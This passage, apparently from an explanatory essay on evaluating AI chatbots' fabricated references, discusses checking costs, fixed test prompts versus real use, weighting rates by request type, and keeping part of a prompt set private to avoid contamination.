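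Software can reduce the work considerably. If it finds good matches for 70% of the references, people could check the 270 unmatched ones and a random 100 of the others. That is 740 checks with two coders, or about 50 days at the same pace. For a test of ten models, the team could check a random sample of each model's unmatched references and use the results to correct that model's rate. Using fewer topics would be a worse way to save money, since topics account for much of the uncertainty.

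### Fixed prompts and real use

Fixed prompts are the best way to compare models, but they may not predict how often users will get a fabricated reference. Xu and colleagues note that people often look for references while drafting a particular argument, whereas they tested models by asking for lists of a set length. Topaz and colleagues used passages from real papers, which is closer to drafting, but they asked for complete bibliographic details that a user might not request.

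Bernstein and colleagues used ChatGPT's ordinary website without forcing search on or off, as a typical user would. Their 7.1% estimate may therefore fairly describe what someone asking those questions would have seen in early 2026. Also running the same prompts with search forced off and with search forced on would have separated the effect of search from that of the model, but it would have tripled the number of runs.

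A fixed test can also be more useful if it reports a separate rate for each kind of request, because a single average can misrepresent groups that ask for different things. Suppose a model fabricates 10% of references on broad topics and 40% on narrow ones. Students who ask about broad topics 90% of the time would see a rate of 13%, while researchers who ask about narrow topics 80% of the time would see 34%.

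The hard part is finding out what people ask for. AI companies have records of real requests, but the records may contain private information, so the companies can't simply publish them. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers to share their requests for references and use those requests to set the weights. The volunteers might not be typical, but their requests would probably be a better guide than a researcher's guess.

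A fixed set of prompts also becomes less useful once it is public, since developers may train their models on it. Researchers could publish half of the prompts and keep the other half private. If a model's fabrication rate falls on the public half but not on the private half, the improvement probably won't carry over to other topics.
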